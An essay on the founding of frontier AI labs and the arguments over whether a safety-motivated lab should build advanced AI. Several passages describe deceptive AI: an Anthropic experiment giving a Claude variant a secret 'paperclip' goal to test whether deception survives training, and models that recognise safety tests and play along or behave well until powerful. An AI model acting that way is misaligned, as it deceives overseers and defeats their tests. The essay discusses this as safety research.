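# AI safety as the founding reason for AI labs, and whether such a lab can be trusted to build the technology

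## The alignment problem and the labs founded to solve it

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, which are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their founders believed this technology could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and gave that danger as a reason for building it themselves.

In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history drawn from more than 80 interviews, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) called it a paradox that the people most worried about AI are among the most determined to create it. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, told them he saw no contradiction. He said the benefits were huge and the goal was "to mitigate the downsides". Whether that answer is good enough depends on how hard the alignment problem turns out to be and how far these companies should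 be trusted to solve it.

### The alignment problem

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. It arises because developers don't write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. They train the model by adjusting a huge network of numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, and they can see the outputs far more easily than the processes inside the network that produce them. The measure is often human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), workers judge sample answers, and developers build a statistical model of those judgments and train the AI system to score well against it. A system that does what people want will pass this training, but a system that has only learned what the judges like to see might pass too.

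An experiment that Vox described in July 2023 illustrates the difficulty. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a version of the company's Claude model with two goals. Users would know about its goal of being helpful, but not about its goal of using the word "paperclip" as many times as possible (a joke about an old thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them). Hubinger wanted to see whether the secret goal would survive standard RLHF. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned him that it might not, since simple deception could be inefficient and training might remove it. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that the team might merely have failed to make the model deceptive enough. If the secret goal disappeared, it would therefore be hard to tell whether RLHF works against deception in general or only against clumsy deception.

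A weak model obsessed with paperclips is harmless, but people who worry about alignment think the problem gets worse as systems become more capable. Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* gives several reasons. Human feedback works as a training signal only while humans can tell good work from bad, and they may struggle to judge a more capable system, just as a chess novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Some failures may also be absent from weak systems, because a model needs a fair understanding of its own situation to deceive its developers. If so, success in fixing today's models is little evidence that the same methods will work on future ones. Tests also become less useful, because a model that passes very hard safety tests may be safe, or it may recognise the tests and play along. Anthropic thought it nearly impossible to tell these cases apart without interpretability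 research, which tries to reverse-engineer what goes on inside the network.

Some parts of the problem may get easier as systems become more capable, though. Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, made this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Legg doubts that anyone can contain a very capable system, so he thinks developers must give it good values from the start. He argues that a consistently ethical system needs an accurate picture of the world, a good understanding of ethics and reliable reasoning, and that at least some of these come with greater capability. Patel objected that a system can understand an ethical code without following it. Legg replied that people should specify the principles and then keep checking the system's reasoning against them. That seems to bring back the problem of the chess novice judging a grandmaster, because people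 would have to check the reasoning, as well as the actions, of a system more capable than they are.

Nobody knows how hard the problem is. Anthropic said it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible and declined to choose. It also conceded that its picture of rapid, transformative progress might be wrong, and that working on AI might have biased it. The founders' case depended only on the chance of disaster being large enough to plan for.

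### DeepMind: safety alongside construction

In 2009, a year before DeepMind was founded, Legg wrote a blog post about the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. From the outside, Legg understood the institute to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could make it safe. Legg thought that relying on a single, heavily constrained project would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that stalled. General ideas about safety would develop in the background until one team made serious progress, and then the effort would turn to making that team's design as safe as possible.

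In a 2011 interview, Legg gave even odds on human-level machine intelligence by 2028, an estimate TIME recalls. He also named AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity within a year or so of reaching human level, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should solve safety before attempting AGI, Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because abstract analysis of such a machine's safety would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of how it would work. Anthropic's founders made much the same argument twelve years later, when far more money was at stake.

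Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's third founder and chief executive, also talked about the danger. According to Metz and colleagues, he told Elon Musk around 2012 that Musk's plan to colonise Mars would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk hadn't thought of that, and soon invested. The reporters say the founders were convinced that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Hassabis also told employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he considered that the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But the company then sold itself to Google, on conditions that included an independent board to oversee any AGI.

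DeepMind had trouble finding people to do safety work. Legg told Patel that the company always had an AGI safety group, but he also said it made its first safety hire in about 2013, three years after it was founded. That researcher would only take the work part-time because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career.

### OpenAI: someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether humanity could stop itself from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that in that case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces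 it.

Most of the founding rationale is already in that message. Altman reasoned that AI was coming regardless, so the remaining choice was who would build it. He asserted that premise without arguing for it, though much of the rationale depends on it. In June he added that the lab should spread the technology widely for "individual empowerment", which seemed to him the safest future, and that "safety should be a first-class requirement". He also proposed holding back a public letter on regulation until the project was under way.

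Musk had his own reasons to distrust Google. According to Metz and colleagues, he and Google's chief executive, Larry Page, argued at Musk's birthday party in July 2015 about whether machines would replace humanity. Page called him a "specieist" for siding with humans, and Musk later described the insult as the last straw. Metz and colleagues trace OpenAI's founding to this quarrel, but the emails show that Altman had proposed a rival to Google about two months before the party. The quarrel may have hardened Musk's distrust without giving him the idea. Musk also distrusted DeepMind's leader, Hassabis. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message in which two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled Musk's fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship".

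None of this appeared in the public announcement of 11 December 2015. In it, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, without any need to generate financial return. The announcement covered the danger in part of one sentence, which said it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". The founders wrote that the world would need a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

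That announcement originally expressed the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn republished this wording on the day in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), and MIT Technology Review quoted it a day later in *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The version on OpenAI's own site now ends the phrase at "as possible", without "safely". The missing word matters a little because it made safety a limit on openness from the start.

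In private, the founders thought of safety as a limit on openness. In a November 2015 email, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, during its legal fight with Musk. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment. Musk agreed. OpenAI put it more mildly in public, writing on an early mission page that it expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

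### Anthropic: leaving OpenAI

Five years later, some of OpenAI's own staff had come to distrust it. Dario Amodei had run its safety team, and his sister Daniela was its vice president of safety and policy. They and several colleagues left in December 2020 after disagreements over how to build AI, and launched Anthropic four weeks later, according to The New Indian Express.

Accounts of the break differ in emphasis. The founders told Vox that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei objected to OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, which he thought was making the lab more commercial. Five people told them that he and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out, and left when that failed. *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* (Harvey, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation,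 describes a personal falling-out that grew into an ideological split. These accounts could all be true, and people who stop trusting a colleague often disagree with him about policy too.

*Core Views* is the fullest written rationale from any of these labs. Anthropic's founders wrote that a major reason for the company's existence was that safety researchers need to work on frontier systems, because large models differ in kind from small ones and develop new behaviour suddenly. They argued that this required an institution that could work with large models and put safety first. Kaplan told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models".

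Anthropic acknowledged in the essay that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that excessive caution might leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It said it planned to commit publicly to develop models beyond a certain capability only if they could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. If the evidence showed that alignment was close to impossible, the company saw its role as alerting the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Amodei has since said in an interview with TIME, quoted by Financial Express, that Anthropic's existence "hopefully causes other organizations to become more like us".

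### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. According to OpenAI, the other founders had refused to give him majority equity and absolute control. He later complained, Fortune (2023) reports, that OpenAI was no longer the nonprofit counterweight to Google he had intended, and in 2023 he started a competitor, xAI. Hagy (2023) noted that, oddly, Musk and Altman were racing each other to build a superintelligence (an AI smarter than people) that would stay aligned with human interests because both believed AI could wipe out humanity.

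Sutskever was the next to leave OpenAI, in May 2024. The previous November, he and other board members had tried to remove Altman because, Metz and colleagues report, they no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. In June 2024, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company's only product would be safe superintelligence, and its founders said this would shield their work from short-term commercial pressure.

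Each new lab after DeepMind was founded partly out of distrust of an earlier one, and DeepMind itself began partly because Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute. Musk feared what Page believed and what Hassabis might do with power, while Amodei's group objected to how Microsoft's money was changing OpenAI's direction. The founding documents are consistent with a series of conscientious people leaving when they saw something go wrong, but also with a series of ambitious people each concluding that he was the safest owner of the technology.

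### What it means to trust a lab

"Can we trust this lab?" runs together at least three questions, and a lab could do well on one and badly on another.

A lab is sincere if its leaders mean what they say about danger. Private letters are better evidence of this than launch posts, and Altman did press safety in his letters to Musk. The same correspondence also shows other motives. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

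Competence here means the ability to make the technology safe. Sincerity won't help if nobody can yet solve the alignment problem, a possibility Anthropic has acknowledged in writing. Skill at building powerful systems doesn't show that a lab can make them safe, either. Musk worried about DeepMind because its researchers were so good at building them.

Trust in a lab also depends on whether its leaders, even if sincere and able, will still act on their stated priorities when a rival is ahead or money is running out. OpenAI faced competitive pressure by February 2016, ten weeks after its launch, when Musk was urging higher salaries on the grounds that the lab must hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". Character matters under such pressure, but so does whether a lab has made a credible commitment, meaning a promise that it will still have reason to keep, or that someone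 can force it to keep, when keeping it requires sacrifice.

There are four main positions on these questions. Supporters of the labs hold that someone will build powerful AI regardless, so careful developers should be at the frontier. Opponents of taking part answer that another lab, however careful, adds to the race and brings the danger closer. Advocates of outside control argue that even a sincere and capable lab needs binding rules and independent inspection, because good intentions give way under competition. The most suspicious critics think the safety rationale mainly serves the labs, by bringing them money, talented staff and influence over their own regulation.

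## The case for building: careful developers should be at the frontier

The founders gave different reasons at different times, but most of them fit one argument:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful people abstain.
2. How safe it is depends partly on who builds it.
3. A careful developer can do more good at the frontier than outside it.
4. That good outweighs the harm the developer does by adding to the competition.

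If all four premises are true, careful people should build, even if they are very pessimistic about the technology. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a research job at a large grantmaker to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's whole future in double digits. He doesn't think its medical and economic benefits currently justify such a risk, and he believes a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from trying to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He thinks the only viable justifications for building it appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it instead.

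A lot depends on the first premise, which Anthropic supported in 2023 mainly with trends. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold each year, researchers had overcome obstacles that looked serious in 2019, and training still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. This is good evidence that progress continues while people keep paying for it, but it doesn't show how fast progress would be if some of the best researchers stopped. Several of Anthropic's founders had themselves contributed to the progress they expected to continue, by working out the scaling laws (the finding that models improve predictably with size and data) and then leading the training of GPT-3, an early large language model.

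Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic's researchers helped to accelerate the field. His better reason for believing the first premise is that some developers' stated beliefs and intentions suggest they would press ahead whatever anyone else did. That bears directly on what rivals would do, though it doesn't show how long they would take.

On the fourth premise, he says he feels worse when he imagines today's AI landscape without Anthropic, but adds that one should also imagine what all its staff would be doing instead. He calls the company net positive "in expectation" but is less sure of this than he would like. His judgment depends on how much good a careful lab can do at the frontier, and supporters describe at least four ways it can do good there.

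### Access to the most capable models

Anthropic's founders emphasized research most. In 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need frontier models. The worst failures might only arise in systems near human level. Some safety methods only work on large models. Researchers need to see how methods and failures change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will have to come from large models. The last reason makes sense if others would build the same thing without studying its dangers, although building a dangerous thing to prove that it's dangerous sounds circular.

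Research access to frontier models is only worth the drawbacks if researchers can't get the important results from weaker models, and the record on this is mixed. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to a written set of principles, so developers need fewer human judgments. This work did need scale, because a model has to be fairly capable before its criticism is useful. Anthropic also classed debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, as work that needs scale.

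Early interpretability research did not need frontier models. Before Anthropic existed, some of its future staff found understandable circuits in image models. They later applied the approach to small language models and found a mechanism that seems to drive much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. To study deception, one of the AI failures that worry people most, Anthropic preferred weak models for safety reasons. It planned to train dangerous traits into models too weak to do harm, as Evan Hubinger did with his paperclip-obsessed Claude, and said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. But researchers still have to check that findings from weak models hold in strong ones.

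Carlsmith's own work is a more recent example of both kinds. He spent much of 2025 writing up, from outside any lab, what he sees as the most promising plan for aligning superintelligence, which required no special access. But he also wanted to learn what the plan would look like in practice and what it was missing, and he thought a lab was the place to do that. His new job, helping to write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, would be hard to do outside the company that trains Claude.

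A lab can have access to a powerful model without selling it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude later, when the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. The research needed a capable model but didn't need customers. But customers and investors pay for the next model, so a research project ends up becoming a competitor.

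Access to frontier models would be failing to serve safety if most of a lab's useful safety results came from models that outsiders could have studied just as well, or if its researchers routinely finished their work after the company had released the model. Access might also help less than it seems to, even when the research is good. Outsiders eventually get models as strong as last year's frontier, so part of the lab's advantage is a head start, which matters only if other developers use the results in time.

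### The race to the top

Anthropic uses the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that one lab's safety practices will push rivals to adopt them. In a press profile shared on Readwise, Dario Amodei admits that "You can't really fight the market head-on", but says Anthropic can lead the whole industry by example. If a lab adopts a safeguard and stays in business, rivals can no longer claim that nobody could afford it. Customers and job applicants may then start to expect the same safeguard from other labs.

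Rivals should be most likely to copy a safety practice when it also improves the product. RLHF, the training method based on human approval, makes models more useful as well as better behaved, and researchers have argued about whether it counts as safety research. Anthropic thought it did, and hoped that showing the commercial value of such work would persuade other developers to invest in safety. But it acknowledged that some alignment methods might be comparatively inefficient. Rivals have no commercial reason to copy those methods, even though they could be the most important ones.

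In his note *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak said he found the company's 2023 essay unpersuasive, partly because it never discussed the incentives of the founders, funders or employees, who would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and never explained why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The race to the top is an attempt to explain why they would, but someone would have to show that it happens.

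In an interview published as The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described the four years since he left OpenAI as almost "a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of doing things. The comparison is a poor test of whether a careful lab can influence its rivals by example, because if Anthropic's example works, OpenAI becomes more like Anthropic and the difference between them shrinks. A large and lasting difference might show that Anthropic is the more careful of the two, but it would also show that OpenAI isn't following its example.

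Better evidence would be a rival adopting an expensive safeguard soon after Anthropic did, with no new law or scandal to explain it. The idea would be doubtful if rivals adopted the language of safety but not the expensive safeguards, or if Anthropic dropped a safeguard because no rival had adopted it.

### Influence on law and policy

Governments move slowly and know less about frontier models than the companies do. A lab that sees changes in AI first can tell officials what is coming. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. In only four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

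A company's warning that its own product is dangerous might also be easier to believe, because the warning could cost it money. Carlsmith says a lab can do good by studying and sharing demonstrations of scary behaviour, advocating the right regulations and pauses, and "freaking out at the right time". He thinks Anthropic should be careful with its credibility, because people will stop listening if it raises the alarm too often.

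All this assumes that officials will trust the people building AI more than they trust outside critics, and that the lab will use the trust to ask for rules that bind itself. The second assumption is hard to check. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that a January 2026 essay by Amodei discussed controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI, and transparency regulations. Export controls might well make the world safer, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Quartz read the same essay partly as "a positioning statement" by the head of a frontier lab. A lab can sincerely support a policy that also benefits it, so its motives are easier to judge when it supports a rule that hurts it more than its rivals. If a lab gave frightening speeches while lobbying to weaken binding rules, that would be evidence that it was using officials'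 trust to avoid regulation. Carlsmith, who says he doesn't know the details of Anthropic's policy work, finds it plausible that he would push harder for some kinds of regulation than the company does.

The most valuable thing a lab could tell the world is that alignment isn't working. Anthropic accepted in 2023 that this would be its job, but warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that it should assume it might be in the worst case until it had enough evidence to the contrary. That's a sensible rule, but a hard one for a company to follow when a convincing alarm would wreck the market for its products. Carlsmith says he is wary of any story about Anthropic's good influence that relies on the company taking such actions when they would cripple its commercial success.

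### Taking the lead from a less careful developer

Sam Altman made an argument of this type in 2015, when he hoped that "someone other than Google" would build AI first. Amodei used it against OpenAI. In The Singju Post transcript, he says his group did not feel that OpenAI's leadership was taking safety seriously. He also applies the argument to countries. Semafor summarises him as saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

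The argument is that a careful lab in the lead can slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken at once, and that it draws investors and researchers away from less careful companies. This helps only if the lab replaces a competitor rather than adding one, is actually more careful than its rivals and doesn't just believe it is, and is willing to use its lead to slow down. The last condition is a strange one to place on a company that got its lead by going fast. The strategy has failed if the lab keeps using its lead to release earlier, or if the rival it overtook responds by hurrying.

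The argument for leading the frontier is in some tension with the argument for research access, since a lab can do most frontier safety research while staying slightly behind the leader. Anthropic seemed at first to want roughly that position. In 2023 it said that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. Carlsmith cites evidence that some early investors believed Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier, which would conflict with what it does now. He thinks the reluctance was genuine, because the company made sacrifices to hold back, but that it didn't last. Supporters persuaded by the research argument may therefore be backing a lab that also needs the leadership argument to justify what it does.

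### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's founders put more weight on distributing the technology widely, as Altman had called for in 2015, than on keeping one careful lab ahead. OpenAI later argued for gradual release as well, so that people would have time to adapt to steadily stronger models and the company could find faults while they were still small. On this view, safety comes partly from having many people hold and test the technology, whereas Anthropic's 2023 rationale relied more on the builder's judgment.

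Gradual release is a good plan if failures show up early and people can recover from the damage, but a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to have to would pass every stage. Wide distribution protects people from a single owner with too much power, but it helps only if ordinary users can defend themselves against the worst ones. The labs now differ less in practice, because Anthropic, which once held Claude back, sells it widely.

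### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

All these mechanisms depend on the assumption that someone else would build the technology anyway. The standard philosophical treatment of that excuse is Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better not to pursue such research, but says, correctly, that another scientist will do the work if he refuses. Glover remarks that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer, because somebody will always take the job. Yet he finds the reasoning very hard to refute, especially for a consequentialist, who judges an act by its results.

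Glover first separates this argument from a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Suppose 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes just one bean from every plate. Each believes he has harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for his share of it, even if nobody could detect that share alone. Likewise, if many companies in an AI race each bring a dangerous system slightly closer, each bears some responsibility for speeding up the race.

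The chemist's excuse is different because he claims there is no share to count. Glover thinks that asking him "What if everyone did that?" doesn't work, because a fair version of the question has to mention that an equally qualified replacement is waiting, and then the answer is the same as before. Ignoring how others will behave can be disastrous. A country might disarm because it would be good if all countries did, then find that it was the only one. Carlsmith responds similarly to the suggestion that Anthropic should shut down alone. He accepts that the race may resemble a dilemma that everyone should coordinate to avoid, but doubts that Anthropic's choice would influence developers determined to continue regardless.

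Glover's argument from side effects was more successful. Replacements are rarely exact. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful work, which the person who takes his place might never have done. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him will think better of weapons research, whereas refusing on principle discredits it slightly and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. In a passage that Stafforini quotes, Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Such effects can also reinforce themselves, as when falling confidence in a currency drives away buyers, which lowers confidence further.

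Glover thinks we should accept the excuse when the side effects are too small to matter. His example is an obscure scientist with a large family to support and almost no chance of finding another job. He contrasts this scientist with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal people would notice. The founders of AI labs are much closer to Russell. When well-known safety researchers start a company, they make the work respectable to other careful people and give investors one more place to put money. The excuse is therefore much better for a junior engineer than for the company's founders.

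The founders could reply that they do claim to make a difference, by doing the job better than whoever would replace them. That makes them less like the chemist and more like the traveller in an example by Bernard Williams, which Glover also discusses. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's paper, calls the traveller Jim. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and they offer to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Glover thinks Jim should accept, because refusing in order to avoid killing anyone himself would put his own virtue above other people's lives.

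If the labs are in Jim's position, they are right to build. But Jim knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, and his taking part doesn't bring more soldiers to the village. Lab founders have to guess how much worse their replacement would be, how soon it would arrive, and how much their own entry will speed up everyone else. Even a short delay would matter if people used it to work on safety. The founders also have a stake in the answer. Carlsmith gives the example of a bad justification in which people say that others will build it anyway when they really want to be part of the action.

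An excuse that depends on other people's recklessness also no longer holds if those people agree to stop. Carlsmith accepts this, and thinks Anthropic should be ready to join the right sort of effort to keep everyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely, and that a time might come when it should drop out of the race alone. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

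## The case against taking part: another careful lab is another racer

Carlsmith believes a wiser world would forbid every company from building superintelligence now, and he took a job at a company that is trying to build it. Opponents of taking part share his belief but think he shouldn't have taken the job. Some think nobody can align such a system with today's methods, so it hardly matters how careful the builder is. Others accept that care might help, but think a careful lab hurries its rivals and makes the work respectable, which does more harm than its research can undo.

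### Careful builders may fail too

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Legg criticised in 2009, and Nate Soares, the institute's current president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They expect everyone to die if a company builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, no matter which company it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that training selects for good outputs, so whatever inner drives happened to produce those outputs survive. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced a species that invented contraception. They expect a superintelligence to want something similarly remote from what its developers intended. It could kill people without hating them, by taking the resources they need to live.

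They also argue that developers will get only one try. Engineers usually learn to make dangerous machines safe by watching early versions fail. Developers of a system that could overpower humanity can practise only on weaker ones, and their methods then have to work the first time on the strong one.

An obvious objection to the comparison with evolution is that developers can test a model, look inside it and retrain it, while evolution couldn't do any of this on purpose. The argument about a single try is harder to answer, but it assumes a fairly sharp line between systems that can't overpower people and systems that can. If abilities grow gradually, a careful developer might learn from failures that do serious but limited damage.

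Whether a careful lab should take part depends a lot on how much its care lowers the chance of disaster. Someone who puts that chance at 99% with a careless developer and 97% with a careful one will want a halt and see little point in a better lab. Someone whose figures are 20% and 10% will see great value in the careful lab, although a halt might still be better.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban work towards superintelligence everywhere and to monitor the advanced chips it requires. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful systems until developers know how to make them safe and the public can control them democratically. Both proposals would restrict a lab's rivals as well as the lab itself. The usual reply, that abstaining leaves the field to less careful people, therefore does not address the campaigners' main demand,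 though it is relevant to what a researcher should do before any treaty exists.

### Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp, calls Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists, meaning they sped up the technology while saying they were making it safer. Ellen thinks this began while they were still at OpenAI, and draws much of the evidence from *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's 2025 history of that company.

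Hao reports that after GPT-2, Dario Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He thought the lead would give his team time to make them safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot. Some colleagues preferred smaller steps.

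The plan to hold the model back didn't last. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers for the resources to build something similar. According to Hao, the managers mostly refused until ChatGPT frightened them more than two years later, though DeepMind did put more into language models. Ellen uses this history to dispute the claim that somebody else would soon have done the same. Google had invented the underlying design and had far more money, but its executives still chose not to scale it up. This is a good objection to calling the technology inevitable, although it doesn't show how long the executives would have waited.

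OpenAI's staff also argued for going faster to avoid what they called a hardware overhang. If researchers hold back while chips get cheaper and more plentiful, somebody can later scale up suddenly, and society gets less warning. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thinks in hindsight that this effect was real, and he guesses that it outweighs all the extra safety work that slower AI progress would have allowed. Ellen replies that training bigger models raises demand for chips and Nvidia responds by making more, so a lab that tries to use up the overhang also helps to create the next one. Christiano might still be right, but his estimate would have to include the additional chips.

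Ellen also objects that safety researchers made scaling these models seem legitimate. If Meta had done it without any talk of safety, Ellen argues, people worried about AI would have recognised the recklessness and opposed it. Because respected safety researchers did it, and publicised their attempts to understand the models, others in the field were unsure whether to object. Worried engineers applied to work for them, and wealthy people who shared their concerns invested in Anthropic. Ellen thinks that after seeing GPT-1 in 2018, the researchers should have refused to go further and looked for allies, even if OpenAI had forced them out.

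Supporters can answer that a protest over such a weak model would have persuaded hardly anyone, and that the protesters would have lost their influence over the strong models that followed. Ellen admits that the case is one-sided and leaves out good things Anthropic's staff have done, and agrees that Anthropic has released its models less recklessly than OpenAI has. But Ellen doesn't accept OpenAI as the standard, since a lab can be less reckless than OpenAI and still be reckless. Ellen judges Anthropic by what responsible people would do, and not, as supporters do, by comparison with the rivals that would exist without it.

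### Each founding leads to another

Ellen also sees a pattern in the history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders win over people who worry about safety, raise money, come to depend on a large technology company and lose the trust of some of their own staff, who leave and start another lab. Even Yudkowsky played a part by introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, their first major investor.

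*Safety Conscious Researchers should leave Anthropic* (Deogin, 2025) is an April Fools' post about the cycle of researchers leaving a lab to found a safer one. It urges worried Anthropic staff to do the same, a step it jokingly says "has literally never happened before". It recommends a nonprofit board with the power to fire the chief executive. OpenAI had such a board, which tried and failed to remove Altman.

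Anthropic's founders could reply that they left because of OpenAI's conduct, and that staying would have lent their names to a company they no longer trusted. That's a fair reason to leave, but it doesn't by itself justify starting a competitor, since they could have gone to a university, a government or a campaign for regulation. To justify the competitor, they need the arguments about research access and influence. Every new group of founders can make those arguments about the lab it has just left, so they don't establish when the cycle should stop.

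### The unilateralist's curse

In a 2016 paper on the unilateralist's curse, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a more general reason to expect too many labs to be founded. The curse arises when several parties can each take some action alone, all want a good outcome, and each has to guess whether the action would do good. If each acts on its own guess, the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic party favours it, even if all the others abstain.

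Suppose that starting a certain kind of AI lab would make the world worse, with a value of −1 on some scale. Ten groups each estimate that value, and a group founds the lab if its estimate is above zero. The estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centered on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. Any one group has about a 16% chance of wrongly founding the lab, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. The lab will very probably be founded even though a typical group judges correctly that it is a bad idea.

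Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that the parties should pool their evidence, let some legitimate body decide, or discount their own enthusiasm. A group in favour of acting should ask why nobody else has acted, since it may have made the largest error. In the example, if every group waited for an estimate above about +1.1, the chance that any of them would found the lab by mistake would drop back to 16%. This higher threshold would rarely prevent a good lab from being founded. If the lab were worth +1, at least one of the ten groups would still found it more than 99% of the time.

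Some of this fits the labs well. Anybody with enough money and talent can start one, and nobody else can veto it. Hao reports that Amodei first raised the idea of leaving OpenAI with his close friend Jared Kaplan, then with his sister and a small circle loyal to his views on safety. Discussing it with people who already agree is a weak check on an optimistic estimate. The group was also "on a clock", as one person who left with Amodei told Hao, because the scaling laws implied that competing would keep getting more expensive.

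The curse fits less well in other ways too. The founders' errors were probably not independent, since they read the same arguments and often knew each other. If every group made the same error, the chance of a mistaken founding would stay at 16% however many groups there were. The example also treats the lab as something that either exists or doesn't, but OpenAI was already building large models when Anthropic's founders left. The curse therefore describes the decision to scale up GPT-3 better than the decision to found Anthropic. And the founders weren't optimistic about AI in general, so the estimate that mattered was of their own influence on it, which people seldom judge impartially.

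Supporters of the labs can also cite the unilateralist's curse in their favor. If the most optimistic party decides whether to build powerful AI, somebody will build it even when most people who could build it think they shouldn't, and that is the first premise of the case for building. A cautious group that corrects for the curse only takes itself out of the race, unless the reckless groups do the same or someone makes them. The curse is therefore a stronger argument for a collective decision than for abstaining alone.

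### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and announced it on the social network X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its knowledge and ability. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote.

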